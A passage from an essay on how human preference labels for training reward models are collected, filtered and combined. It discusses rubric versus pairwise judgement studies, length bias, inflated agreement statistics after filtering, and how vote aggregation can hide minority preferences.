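The formula is also relevant to how well a model could predict people's choices. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. The researchers treat this figure as a practical upper bound for a model trained on the labels, and conclude that their model, at 65.68%, has closed most of the gap to that bound.

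But a model's choices don't have to vary as people's do, so it can pick the more popular response every time. If experts picked the more popular response with the same probability in every pair, that probability would be 0.83, and the model could match at most 83% of individual judgements. If the experts all agreed on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, the limit would be 71.4%. The researchers' ceiling is therefore the lowest compatible with their data, and their model may have more room to improve than they suggest. The limit is higher still if the labels are majority votes, because a majority of three experts picks the more popular response more reliably than one expert does.

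### Whether a better noise model would be enough

Someone who already expects labels to be noisy can treat an annotator's inconsistency as a statistical problem that existing models can handle. If a person picks one response 80% of the time, the plain Bradley-Terry model can represent this by giving that response a score 1.39 higher than the other's. More complex versions can estimate a separate error rate for each annotator or allow some pairs to be noisier than others.

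Ghafouri and colleagues accept part of this objection. They agree that an annotator who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. But they argue that the four types of response need different treatment, and that a single noise model with more parameters would obscure this. A constructed preference contains some information about what somebody values, as long as the question is asked in the same way, while a non-attitude contains none. They add that the noise is not symmetrical, because less consistent annotators gave lower harm scores.

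The argument about symmetry is weaker than the one about types. It relies on the spread of scores within themes, which is a doubtful measure of inconsistency, and a model with a term for each annotator's leniency could account for much of the pattern. The argument about types is stronger because one judgement per pair does not show whether a person slightly prefers one response or has no preference, and adding parameters does not supply that information. Repeated judgements would, so better data may help more than new categories.

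In the gambling experiments, the students' pricing errors were mostly in the same direction, so repeating the question and averaging thousands of prices would still have put the riskier bet ahead, with increasing confidence. Lichtenstein and Slovic could see the problem only because they had asked for the same preference in two ways.

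## Whether separate criteria add up to an overall preference

The students in the gambling experiments often chose one bet but put a higher price on the other. A similar mismatch can occur in preference projects that ask about several criteria. An annotator may have decided which response is more relevant, which is more truthful and which is more natural, but these judgements do not determine which response is better overall. The annotator can weigh them mentally, or the designer can combine them with a formula, and the two methods sometimes lead to different choices.

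### The same scores with different weights

Suppose an annotator scores two responses from 1 to 5 on three of the ELOQUENT project's criteria. Response A answers the question directly and reads easily but gets a fact wrong. Response B is factually correct but is stiff and strays a little from the question.

| Criterion | Score for A | Score for B | First set of weights | Second set of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
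| Relevance | 5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Truthfulness | 3 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Naturalness | 5 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Weighted total for A | | | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Weighted total for B | | | 3.9 | 4.4 |

The usual formula multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. With the first set of weights, A gets 0.5 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.6 and beats B. With the second set, B wins. Both sets are reasonable. The first might suit someone who wants a bedtime story about the Moon, and the second someone who asks how much medicine to give a child. The scores are the same under both sets, so more careful scoring would not settle which response is better.

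Even with equal weights, the result depends on how the designer has divided up the criteria. Here, equal weights would favour A by 4.33 to 4.00. But if the form had two questions about truthfulness, one about false statements and one about misleading omissions, and B won both by 5 to 3, equal weights would favour B by 4.25 to 4.00.

A weighted total also lets a strength make up for a weakness, which is not always what people want. A rule that rejects any response scoring below 4 on truthfulness would pick B whatever the weights were. Nvidia's ranked list of priorities for HelpSteer2-Preference is another way to avoid numerical weights.

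This problem matters only when criteria conflict, so its practical importance depends on how often they do. If A were at least as good as B on every criterion and better on one, A would win with any positive weights.

### Ostrogorski's paradox

Combining several people's judgements adds another difficulty, even if they all weight the criteria equally. In the table below, each annotator prefers whichever response wins on most of their own criteria.

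| | Relevance | Truthfulness | Naturalness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | A | A | B | A |
| Second annotator | A | B | A | A |
| Third annotator | B | B | B | B |
| Majority | A | B | B | A |

Two of the three annotators prefer A overall, but B wins on two of the three criteria. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox and know it from elections in which the winning party holds the less popular position on most issues.

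No annotator in the table has made a mistake. The first two narrowly prefer A, by two criteria to one, while the third prefers B on all three, so B wins five of the nine individual judgements even though A wins the overall vote. The overall vote does not show how narrow the first two preferences are. Counting by criterion reflects the third annotator's clear preference, but it can choose a response that most annotators like less.

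If all nine judgements were coin tosses, the two ways of counting would give different winners in 72 of the 512 possible patterns, or 14%. The real figure is probably lower because an annotator who prefers a response on one criterion tends to prefer it on others too. A project that publishes majority labels for each criterion and for overall quality can still end up with pairs like this one. A model trained to combine the criterion labels would learn to favour B, even though most annotators would choose A.

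### JudgmentBench

To test whether people judge better with or without criteria, researchers need a standard of quality that comes from neither method. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, tried to build one for legal work. They took 30 tasks from a private collection owned by Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. The tasks included rewriting an indemnification clause in the client's favour and drafting questions for jury selection.

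For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents at three intended levels of quality: excellent, good and intermediate. The prompt asked for the same level on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance. The model wrote 50 versions for each task and level so that the results would not depend on one unusually good or bad document.

Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience judged the documents. Eleven worked at two large US law firms, and the others came through Snorkel AI, a data company. For each task, a lawyer received three documents, one at each level, and either scored them all with a rubric or compared each pair. The lawyers switched method with every task and produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise judgements. Legal experts had written a separate rubric for each task, with 2 to 26 criteria. The rubrics awarded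 points for structure, style and substance and deducted them for faults such as invented facts.

| | Pairwise judgements | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Share favouring the document of higher intended quality | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means that the three levels came out in the intended order, and 0 means that their order had no relation to the intended one. The 0.908 describes the order after combining everyone's judgements, so it does not mean that a single lawyer could nearly always recognise the better document. About 17 lawyers compared documents for each task. If each has a two-thirds chance of favouring the better document, a majority of 17 will favour it more than nine times in ten.

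Combining the rubric scores did not help in the same way. Random rankings of only three levels would average at least 0.150 across 30 tasks more than one time in ten. The rubric totals therefore provide little evidence of the intended order, even though each is also based on scores from about 17 lawyers.

### Length and other limits of the legal study

In 99.3% of the comparisons, the document of higher intended quality was also the longer one. Someone who always picked the longer document would have chosen the intended better document far more often than the lawyers did. The lawyers did not always pick the longer document, but length may still have influenced them.

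Yang and colleagues tested this by asking 12 of the lawyers to make 300 more comparisons. Each lawyer saw pairs they had already judged, with the excellent document unchanged. Claude had rewritten the weaker document, making it longer than the excellent one by about as much as it had been shorter before. The lawyers had chosen the excellent document in 70.3% of the original pairs, but they chose it in only 43.7% of the new ones.

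To estimate the part that length played, Yang and colleagues assume that being longer helps the excellent document as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else changes. With $L$ for the effect of length and $Q$ for everything else:

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L \qquad\qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

This gives $L = 0.133$ and $Q = 0.070$. Length thus accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance, with a wide 95% interval of about 44% to 94%.

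With length balanced, the lawyers would choose the excellent document 57.0% of the time, close to the 54.2% for rubrics. But nobody scored the new documents with rubrics, and those scores might have changed too, so we can't conclude that pairwise judgement has almost no advantage left. A preference for length also isn't necessarily a bias. A longer memo may cover an objection that the shorter one misses, and asking Claude for more words may have improved the weaker document.

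The standard itself is also open to doubt, since "excellent" means only that the prompt asked for excellent work. Lawyers with four to seven years of experience favoured the document of higher intended quality 74.3% of the time, compared with 55.7% for those with 20 years or more, although senior lawyers presumably recognise good legal work at least as well as junior ones. Only seven lawyers were in the senior group, so the gap may reflect a few people's tastes. It could also mean that senior lawyers value something other than what the prompt produced, perhaps brevity.

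The rubrics may also have been a poor match for the differences between the documents. In a sample of five rubrics, 67 of the 84 criteria corresponded to one of the six qualities in the prompt, mostly completeness. A document could therefore be much stronger on nuance or judgement without gaining many points. On any single criterion, documents of different levels received the same score about three quarters of the time. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that other rubrics might have done better.

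The weighting problem also occurred in the study. When GPT-5.4 applied the same rubrics, better documents earned more points but also lost more points.

| Intended quality | Points earned | Points deducted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 9.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Good | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Excellent | 10.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

The excellent documents earned the most points but had the lowest totals after deductions. They were longer, which left more room for mistakes and may explain the deductions. Without deductions, the share of tasks on which excellent documents outscored intermediate ones rose from 37% to 83%, so the ranking depended on how heavily the rubric weighted faults relative to merits. Removing deductions made little difference to the lawyers' own scores (57% to 63%), so deductions cannot explain why their rubric totals did so poorly.

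### Separating criteria from comparison

In JudgmentBench, lawyers with a rubric scored one document at a time against separate criteria, while the others compared two documents side by side without criteria. The better results for pairwise judgement could come from the side-by-side comparison or from the absence of criteria.

In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) collected error marks and overall preferences separately. Professional translators judged the same translations in three ways. In the first, they looked at one translation and marked each error with a category and a severity. In the second, they marked errors the same way but saw two translations side by side. In the third, they saw both translations and only said which was better. The same three people judged each translation in all three ways.

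| Method | Agreement, Chinese to English | Agreement, English to German | Time per translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking errors in one translation | 0.218 | 0.235 | (baseline) |
| Marking errors side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 | about 20% more |
| Choosing the better one | 0.238 | 0.240 | about 60% less |

The agreement figures are values of Krippendorff's alpha. Agreement rose when translators could compare translations while using the same error categories, and it was highest when they had both the comparison and the categories. Only the German result for side-by-side marking is a large improvement, and it rests on 104 passages. Still, these results give no evidence that criteria reduce agreement. Some of the disadvantage of rubrics in the legal study may therefore have come from scoring documents one at a time.

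Song and colleagues also found a likely reason in how consistently translators marked errors. When two English translations contained the same error, translators marked it consistently 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately and 68% of the time if they saw them together. A translation scored alone can therefore lose points for an error that goes unnoticed in the other.

The error-marking method uses fixed weights of 5 penalty points for a major error and 1 for a minor one. In one example, a translation from Chinese has a major error, calling Covid the "new crown epidemic", and a minor grammatical one, for a penalty of 6. The other translation has three minor errors, for a penalty of 3. The ratio between the weights is explicit, though reasonable people could prefer a different one.

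Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, compared ratings with pairwise judgements on the same five dimensions. Fifteen experts, five for each of three genres, rated 150 Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colouring, composition, artistic conception and overall quality, and also compared paintings in pairs on each dimension. The experts' rankings agreed more closely when derived from comparisons than when derived from ratings. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings.

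The test somewhat favours pairwise comparison, because each expert compared each painting about 24 times on each dimension but rated it only once, and a five-point scale for 50 paintings forces many ties. Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage of pairwise comparison remained in control experiments with equal numbers of judgements. They also cite work by Bansal and colleagues in which the same annotators' ratings and rankings disagreed on a substantial share of items. This disagreement looks similar to, but milder than, the preference reversals with bets.

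Comparisons cannot show whether a painting is good, because a mediocre painting will win most of its comparisons if the others are worse. Ratings can show this, so Zhao and colleagues combined the two. They took paintings whose ratings the experts largely agreed on, used them as fixed points on the 1-to-5 scale, and placed the others between them according to the comparisons. They did this with two statistical methods, whose scores differed by an average of 0.157 points, compared with 0.282 without the fixed points.

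The evidence for LLM judges is less consistent. In the legal study, all eight models that Yang and colleagues tried picked the document of higher intended quality more often in comparisons than with rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 89.0% of the time in comparisons and 46.5% with rubrics. But a model that tends to pick longer documents would also do well in these comparisons, and nobody repeated the length test with models.

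He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, found the opposite when they used a model's judgements as training data. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored responses to the same prompts in several ways, and the researchers trained a smaller model on the resulting preferences. The smaller model averaged 34.0 on five benchmarks before this training. Its average rose to 43.5 when the larger model scored responses one at a time with a simple prompt, 41.5 when it scored them in pairs, and 40.3 when it also received detailed guidelines for each task and had to explain its scores.

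He et al. suggest that putting two responses in one prompt may overload the model and that a detailed checklist restricts what it considers. The result is weak evidence about human annotators, who struggle with different things. Another language model wrote the detailed guidelines, so they may not have been good. The two studies also measured different outcomes, and the method that best recovers an intended order does not necessarily produce the best training data.

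### Explaining a verdict

Even if rubrics were somewhat worse at identifying the better response, there would be reasons to use them. A client who hears that one memo beat another in 60% of comparisons does not learn what was wrong with the losing memo. A rubric can show that the memo lost two points for omitting a filing deadline, and the client can check whether the deadline is missing and whether the omission deserved a two-point deduction. Yang and colleagues consider such auditing a good reason to keep rubrics, despite their own results.

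A rubric's detail affects how much it reveals about a judgement. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of detail. A holistic rubric uses a single overall judgement, an analytic one has a score for each of several dimensions, and an atomic one breaks these dimensions down into yes-or-no questions. An answer to "Does the memo give the filing deadline?" is easier to check than a score of 3 for completeness. But the designer of a rubric with 20 such questions still needs a rule for adding up the answers, and has more weights to choose as the number of questions grows.

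### How well criteria predict overall choices

A study of synthetic speech suggests that the choice of weights may sometimes hardly matter. In *SPEECHCRITIC* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), native Japanese listeners heard an English recording and two Japanese versions of it. They said which version was better, or called a tie, on five dimensions: the speaker's voice, emotion, timing, pronunciation, and audio artefacts such as glitches. They also chose an overall winner, with no ties allowed. Counting each dimension as one equal vote predicted the overall choice in 93.0% of a set of 315 comparisons.

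For comparison, on a separate test set, one listener chose the same overall winner as the majority of a three-person panel that included that listener 85.8% of the time. The five dimensions therefore seem to have captured nearly everything that mattered in these listeners' overall choices.

Two features of the study make the 93.0% less surprising. First, listeners called a tie in 55.1% of their judgements on single dimensions, so on average only about two of the five dimensions had a winner that could conflict with the others. Second, the same listeners judged both the dimensions and the overall preference. Someone who already prefers one version may also rate it higher on emotion and timing (a halo effect). Having separate groups judge the dimensions and the overall preference would have been a harder test.

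Conflicts were also rare in the seven-language ELOQUENT data (about a tenth of the pairs), but its designers had left out many of the prompts likely to cause them.

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result. It uses an existing dataset in which experts judged how well five language models followed 50 instructions. The experts gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5 and answered a yes-or-no question about each requirement in the instruction. Although both methods measured how well the answers followed the instructions, they ranked the answers rather differently. Kendall's tau was 0.534, where 1 means that two rankings put every pair in the same order and 0 means that they are unrelated. Ignoring ties, the two methods put about 77% of pairs in the same order.

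Huynh and colleagues ranked answers by the share of requirements they met, which gives every requirement equal weight. For example, an instruction might ask for a summary of a contract, in three sentences, without jargon and with a title. An answer that met the other three requirements but did not summarise the contract would score 75%, the same as a good summary that lacked only a title. An expert giving an overall score would be unlikely to score these two answers the same. Some of the mismatch between the ranking and experts' overall scores may also come from experts changing their minds, which is hard to separate from the effect of equal weighting without repeated judgements.

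The main question was whether splitting an overall judgement into criteria brings a language model's scores closer to people's. It did not do so consistently. On the instruction data, GPT-4o's overall scores had a tau of 0.536 with the experts' overall scores. When GPT-4o answered the yes-or-no questions one at a time, its answers had a tau of 0.464 with the experts' answers. When it answered all the questions in one prompt, the tau dropped to 0.167 because the model said "yes" far too readily.

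On one student essay topic, GPT-4o agreed with human scores more closely on most separate criteria (0.362 to 0.497) than on overall quality (0.437). On a second topic, it agreed less closely on all four criteria (0.627 to 0.673) than on overall quality (0.695). The first topic had the more complex overall rubric, and Huynh and colleagues suggest that splitting a rubric into separate criteria helps mainly when it is complex. Adding example essays and more context raised GPT-4o's agreement on every criterion, so unclear instructions probably caused some of the disagreement.

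### Training on rubrics

A rubric can also replace a reward model in training. An LLM judge scores each response on the rubric, and the total becomes the reward. Yang and colleagues cite two studies of this approach. Viswanathan and colleagues found that models trained this way followed instructions better than models trained with preference-based reward models. Gunjal and colleagues found that in medicine and science, rubrics worked better than asking a judge for one direct score.

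Both results come from tasks that suit separate criteria. Instructions often contain requirements that a judge can check one by one, and Yang and colleagues observe that medicine and science have unusually clear reference answers from which to write a rubric. Requests for a negotiation strategy or for advice on regaining enthusiasm for a career have neither. Yang and colleagues did not train any models, but other researchers could use their paired data to train and compare models.

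In a small, direct test, Huo and colleagues trained a speech judge with different rewards. Rewarding only the correct overall verdict left its accuracy unchanged at about 69.5%. Also rewarding correct judgements on the separate dimensions, but only when the overall verdict was right, raised accuracy to 71.8%, a difference of about seven of the 290 test comparisons. However, the judge became worse at the separate dimensions, probably because the reward ignored any dimension labelled as a tie and so let performance there drift.

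### Naming criteria without fixing their weights

Projects can name criteria and still let annotators decide how much each one matters. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, experts with at least a master's degree chose the better of two long research reports. They were told to consider usefulness, coherence, completeness and how well the report met the need behind the question, but were given no weights. An expert could therefore put accuracy first when judging a report on drug interactions and give readability more weight in one on travel.

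The experts agreed more about law and regulation (Fleiss' kappa of 0.503) than about the arts (0.348). The dataset records only their choices, so we can't tell whether the arts experts weighed the four factors differently or saw different strengths in the reports. Leaving the weights open avoids imposing one trade-off on every prompt, but the choices alone don't reveal which trade-offs the annotators made.

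Yang and colleagues propose something similar for legal work, where lawyers would use the rubric as a guide to what to look at while comparing two documents. They did not test this, but a third group of lawyers who compared documents with the rubric beside them would have shown whether the criteria help or hinder. The side-by-side error marking in the translation study is the closest existing test, and its results are encouraging, at least for agreement.

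### Rubrics learned from choices

Designers can also collect overall choices first and work out the criteria afterwards. The research-report project did this with a language model that writes a rubric for each question. Each item in the rubric has a title, a description and a weight. A second model scores both reports on every item, and each report's total is the weighted average of its scores. The rubric gets a reward of +1 if the report the experts preferred has the higher total, and −1 otherwise. Over thousands of pairs, the first model learns to write rubrics that reproduce the experts' choices.

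In the example, response A beats response B whenever the weight on relevance plus twice the weight on naturalness exceeds twice the weight on truthfulness. If the experts chose B, training would reward the second set of weights and penalise the first. A single choice rules out only some of the possible weights, but choices on many similar questions rule out more.

The researchers tested the rubrics on about 565 pairs that they had kept out of training.

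| Method | Pairs in the experts' order |
|---|---|
| One general rubric written by people | 48.8% |
| GPT-5 choosing directly, without a rubric | 59.9% |
| GPT-5 writing a rubric for each question | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-30B writing a rubric, before training | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-30B trained on another model's opinion of its rubrics | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-30B trained on the experts' choices | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-30B trained on both | 65.7% |

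The general rubric did no better than chance. The researchers had removed clearly weak reports before the experts saw them, so this result fits the legal study, in which rubrics also failed to separate documents that differed in subtler ways. Writing a rubric first made almost no difference for GPT-5. Training a model on the experts' choices did help, and it helped more than training it to write rubrics that another model rated highly. A rubric can therefore look sensible without predicting what people prefer.

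With so few test pairs, differences of one or two points mean little. The best version puts about a third of the pairs in the wrong order. Some of these errors are unavoidable because the experts often disagreed with one another, but the learned criteria also do not fully account for the experts' overall preferences.

The learned rubrics were much more useful as a training signal. A system for writing research reports scored 41.8 on a public benchmark before training. Training with the general rubric raised this to 42.9, with GPT-5's rubrics to 43.4, and with the learned rubrics to 49.3. LLM judges score the reports on comprehensiveness, depth, readability and following instructions, so the gain does not show that people would like the reports more. The main experiments also did not include a system trained with an ordinary reward model built from the same expert choices, so it is unclear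 how much of the gain comes from having criteria and how much from having the experts' preferences in any form.

Learned rubrics are meant to be as transparent as written criteria without requiring experts to write them. Anyone can read an item and object to its weight. But the reward depends only on which report wins, so an item can get a high weight even if it didn't matter to the experts. If they tended to choose longer reports because these looked more thorough, a large weight on "comprehensive coverage" would predict their choices well, even if few of them had checked the coverage. The researchers judged the rubrics by their results and did not audit every item. They could learn more by asking the experts what decided their choices on a few hundred pairs and comparing the answers with the learned weights.

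## Turning judgements into a preference label

A training pair needs a winner, or at least a numerical label, even if its annotators disagreed. Designers therefore have to decide which answers annotators can give, which judgements to keep and how to combine them. Any of these decisions can change which response wins.

### Answer options

The simplest way to get a preference label is to make annotators choose one response. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Nvidia offered six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no tie. Wang and colleagues left out the tie so that annotators couldn't avoid choosing and would look harder for small differences. This seems to have worked to some extent. Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores, so some preferences did not show up in the scores.

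The form may also have produced some unanimous choices. Three people who guessed would all pick the same response a quarter of the time, and the rule to choose the shorter of two equal responses would make them match more often. A forced choice also looks the same whether someone slightly prefers one response or can't tell the two apart.

A tie option keeps that difference. But the Bradley-Terry formula has no outcome for a tie, so designers usually drop ties or count them as half a win for each side. Suppose two models are compared 100 times, with 15 wins for one, 5 for the other and 80 ties. If the ties are dropped, the leader wins 75% of comparisons and the score gap is 1.10. Counting them as half wins reduces the leader's share to 55% and the gap to 0.20. The larger gap reflects only the 20 comparisons in which someone had a preference.

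Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?*, compared language models on their ideas for images and left ties out of their main scores. They also turned some of the ideas into pictures and had three people judge each pair. When a majority picked a winner, their choice matched the text-based ranking in 142 of 147 pairs (96.6%). Luo and colleagues also report that the match falls to 89.9% when the 11 pairs the majority called a tie are included, so readers can see how much the ties affect the result.

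Nvidia's equivalent of the "both are bad" button is "Neither response is valid", which annotators choose when both responses are so poor that picking a winner is pointless. HelpSteer2-Preference ignored only those votes, while HelpSteer3-Preference dropped the whole pair if even one annotator chose the option. Either way, the reward model isn't trained on the judgement that both responses were unacceptable.

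*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. When annotators test whether a character keeps to its description, they tag each response that violates it. If both responses do, the annotators write a better one. This takes longer than clicking a button, but it gives the model a good answer to learn from.

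Strength of preference is the other common addition. Wang and colleagues coded "slightly better" as 1, "better" as 2 and "much better" as 3, and tried two ways of using these values in training. The first multiplies the penalty for a label by its strength. If a reward model already scores the numbered list of career ideas one point above the longer answer, the penalty for a label preferring the list is normally 0.31, but rises to 0.94 if the label is "much better". The second subtracts the strength from the score gap before calculating the penalty, which trains the model to leave a wider gap when the preference is stronger.

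Multiplying raised the score on RewardBench from 91.5 to 92.7, while subtracting left it at 91.5. When Wang and colleagues started from a model already trained on helpfulness scores, it scored 92.7 without using strength, 93.7 with multiplication and 93.0 with subtraction. These gains are small. Multiplication would also make Scale AI's labels count about twice as much as Translated's where its annotators tended to say "better" and Translated's said "slightly better", even if the difference came from how each company trained its staff.

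Strength of preference is also different from confidence. An annotator may be certain that one answer is slightly better, or may suspect that the other contains a dangerous error. Both judgements might be recorded as "slightly better" on Nvidia's scale. Asking about confidence separately would let a project send the second case to someone who can check it. The ELOQUENT form's option for unsure annotators was a crude way of asking about confidence.

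### Keeping the judgements that agree

Wang and colleagues at Nvidia filtered the HelpSteer2 ratings in several steps before publishing them. Three people rated each response. If their helpfulness scores were more than two points apart, two more people rated it, and only the three ratings in closest agreement were kept. Reviewers checked every rating at least twice and removed raters whom they did not trust or who often disagreed with others. Finally, the team dropped the pairs on which the raters' helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points, about 10% of the total.

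By the end, about half of all annotations had been removed. The published averages suggest that the rule of three was not the main reason. Each response had 3.41 ratings on average, so keeping three would remove about 12% of ratings, and also dropping a tenth of the pairs would bring the loss to roughly a fifth. If the 3.41 includes every rating collected, most of the remaining loss must have come from the reviews and the removal of annotators. Removing annotators who often disagree with others may eliminate the ratings of someone with consistent minority preferences from the whole dataset, not just from single pairs.

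| Dataset | Stage | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness | First annotations | 0.465 |
| | After clearer guidelines, reviews and keeping three ratings | 0.706 |
| | After dropping the most disputed pairs | 0.791 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | All choices | 0.489 |
| | After keeping three choices and dropping wide splits | 0.843 |
| | After dropping pairs that average to zero | 0.878 |

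Agreement figures measured after filtering are hard to interpret because the filtering selects for agreement. Suppose five annotators label each pair by tossing a coin instead of reading the responses, and a project keeps the three votes that agree most. With only two possible votes, at least three of the five must match. The annotators would then seem unanimous on every pair, and kappa would rise from 0 to 1.

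A graded scale weakens this effect because five scores need not include three identical ones. If five people chose scores from 0 to 4 at random, three would be identical only 29% of the time. But the three closest scores would still have a weighted kappa of about 0.82. Under HelpSteer2's rule, which adds two people only when the scores differ widely, random scores would have a kappa of about 0.67.

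HelpSteer2's annotators agreed more than they would have by chance. Their kappa was 0.465 before any selection, and only about a fifth of responses seem to have needed extra ratings, compared with 48% if the scores had been random. But the selection procedure can produce a kappa of 0.67 even from random scores, so kappas of 0.706 or 0.791 after selection are a poor measure of how much the annotators agreed.

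For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues coded the choices from −3 (Response 1 much better) to +3 (Response 2 much better), with no zero. For each pair, they kept the three choices closest to each other. They dropped the pair if these were still more than two points apart, and otherwise rounded their average. If the result was zero, as with −1, −1 and +1, they left the pair out of training, which removed another 22%.

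Together, these rules remove all visible disagreement about the winner. Opposite votes can be within two points of each other only if both are slight, and two slight votes one way and one the other always round to zero. So whenever a training pair has three remaining votes, all three favour the same response. If those annotators had picked "slightly better", "better" or "much better" at random, kappa would still have been about 0.86, barely below the published 0.878.

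Extra annotators can also make it look as if people agree on a disputed pair. Wang and colleagues give the example of four votes, −3, −1, +2 and +3. The three closest, −1, +2 and +3, span four points, which is too wide, so the pair is excluded. Any fifth vote would have kept it in, because at least three of five votes must fall on the same side, and votes on one side are never more than two points apart. A fifth vote of +2 would make the label "Response 2 is better", and −2 would make it "Response 1 is better". Either label would appear unanimous because it would be based only on the three votes that agree.

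HelpSteer3-Preference uses the same procedure, except that the published data include the pairs that average to zero. Its kappa of 0.890 has the same problem.

Filtering can improve a label, for example by dropping a fourth annotator's vote when the other three agree and the fourth skipped half an answer. Wang and colleagues also recognise that some disagreement is legitimate. They chose HelpSteer2's two-point limit as a compromise, partly because ratings can differ through personal preference. In the HelpSteer3-Preference paper, they attribute large splits either to a task that is too subjective or to annotators who missed something. But the rule uses only the votes, which do not show which of these caused a split.

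A project could get a fairer figure by showing a sample of the finished pairs to new annotators, whose votes did not help determine the labels, and reporting how often they choose the stored winner.

### One pair, several possible labels

The way votes are combined can reverse a label even if every annotator was careful. Suppose five people compare the two answers about regaining enthusiasm for a career. Three find the numbered list slightly better. The other two are worn out themselves and find the longer answer much better. If positive scores favour the list, the votes are +1, +1, +1, −3 and −3. The list wins by majority vote, but the mean score of −0.6 favours the longer answer.

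| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | The list wins |
| Average of all five, rounded | The longer answer is slightly better (−0.6, rounded to −1) |
| Average of the three closest | The list is slightly better, with no dissent |
| Every judgement kept | Three labels for the list and two for the longer answer |
| Mean and spread | Mean of −0.6, standard deviation of 1.96 |

Majority vote counts each person equally, however strong their preference. Averaging accounts for strength, but it assumes that "much better" means the same thing to everyone and should count three times as much as "slightly better". Nvidia's method averages the judgements that remain after removing the two people with the strongest views.

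A majority label also does not record how close the vote was. A three-to-two vote gets the same label as a five-to-nothing vote, and in both cases training pushes the winner's predicted probability towards 1. If the project keeps every judgement from the three-to-two vote, or stores the winner's share as a "soft label" of 0.6, the penalty is lowest when the predicted probability is also 0.6, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.41. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses soft labels of this kind and compares them with majority labels and with models that predict a spread as well as an average.

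Some methods model only part of the disagreement between annotators. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that predicts how likely a response is to belong to each of several quality levels. If one annotator calls two responses good and normal, and another calls them good and bad, the model can represent both views. But the method treats disagreement as legitimate only when the winner stays the same, as it does here, and removes contradictory labels as noise. The split over the career answers would therefore not count as legitimate disagreement.

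*Hidden Consensus* (2026) raises the related objection that a method can account for different groups of annotators and still produce one preferred answer where several were acceptable. It also cites Prabhakaran and colleagues, who found that majority voting can under-represent some social groups. The effect would build up over a dataset if the same people were usually in the minority.

### What a pooled share hides

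Storing every vote does not by itself reveal why people disagree. Suppose 70% of people choose A with probability 0.95, and the other 30% choose B with probability 0.95. The share of votes for A is then

$$0.70 \times 0.95 + 0.30 \times 0.05 = 0.68$$

When A wins 68% of the votes, a Bradley-Terry model puts A ahead by $\ln(0.68/0.32)$, or 0.75. The gap is the same whether everyone mildly prefers A and chooses it 68% of the time, or a large group nearly always wants B but A still wins 68% overall.

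Collecting more votes won't separate the two populations if each person votes only once, because two people drawn at random agree 56% of the time in both. Asking the same people again would separate them easily, since people in the divided population repeat their choice 90% of the time, compared with 56% in the mild one. Recording strength of preference also helps, because the mild population should mostly answer "slightly better", while the divided one should produce strong votes on both sides.

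Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but is not given to the reward model. It can be the annotator's identity, their mood or the criterion they had to apply. In their example, a company trains a chatbot for college applicants on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. The high-income customers prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, which helps most users slightly but greatly harms the students who need the grant.

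Each vote has the same weight whether the person would lose a minute or a university place. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant and the other 20% gain 10. The average user gains 1.2 points, but 80% of the votes go against mentioning the grant.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that a reward model that pools such votes ranks responses by their Borda count, the average share of votes that a response wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair of responses, and no limit on the scores the model can assign. The resulting ranking can differ from what a majority wants. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to both B and C, but the model ranks B first because B wins an average of 70% of votes and A wins 60%.

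| Response | Votes against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

Most people prefer response A to response B, but B gets the highest score because it always beats response C. Without C in the data, A would score highest. Adding weak responses to a dataset could therefore change the order of the good ones.

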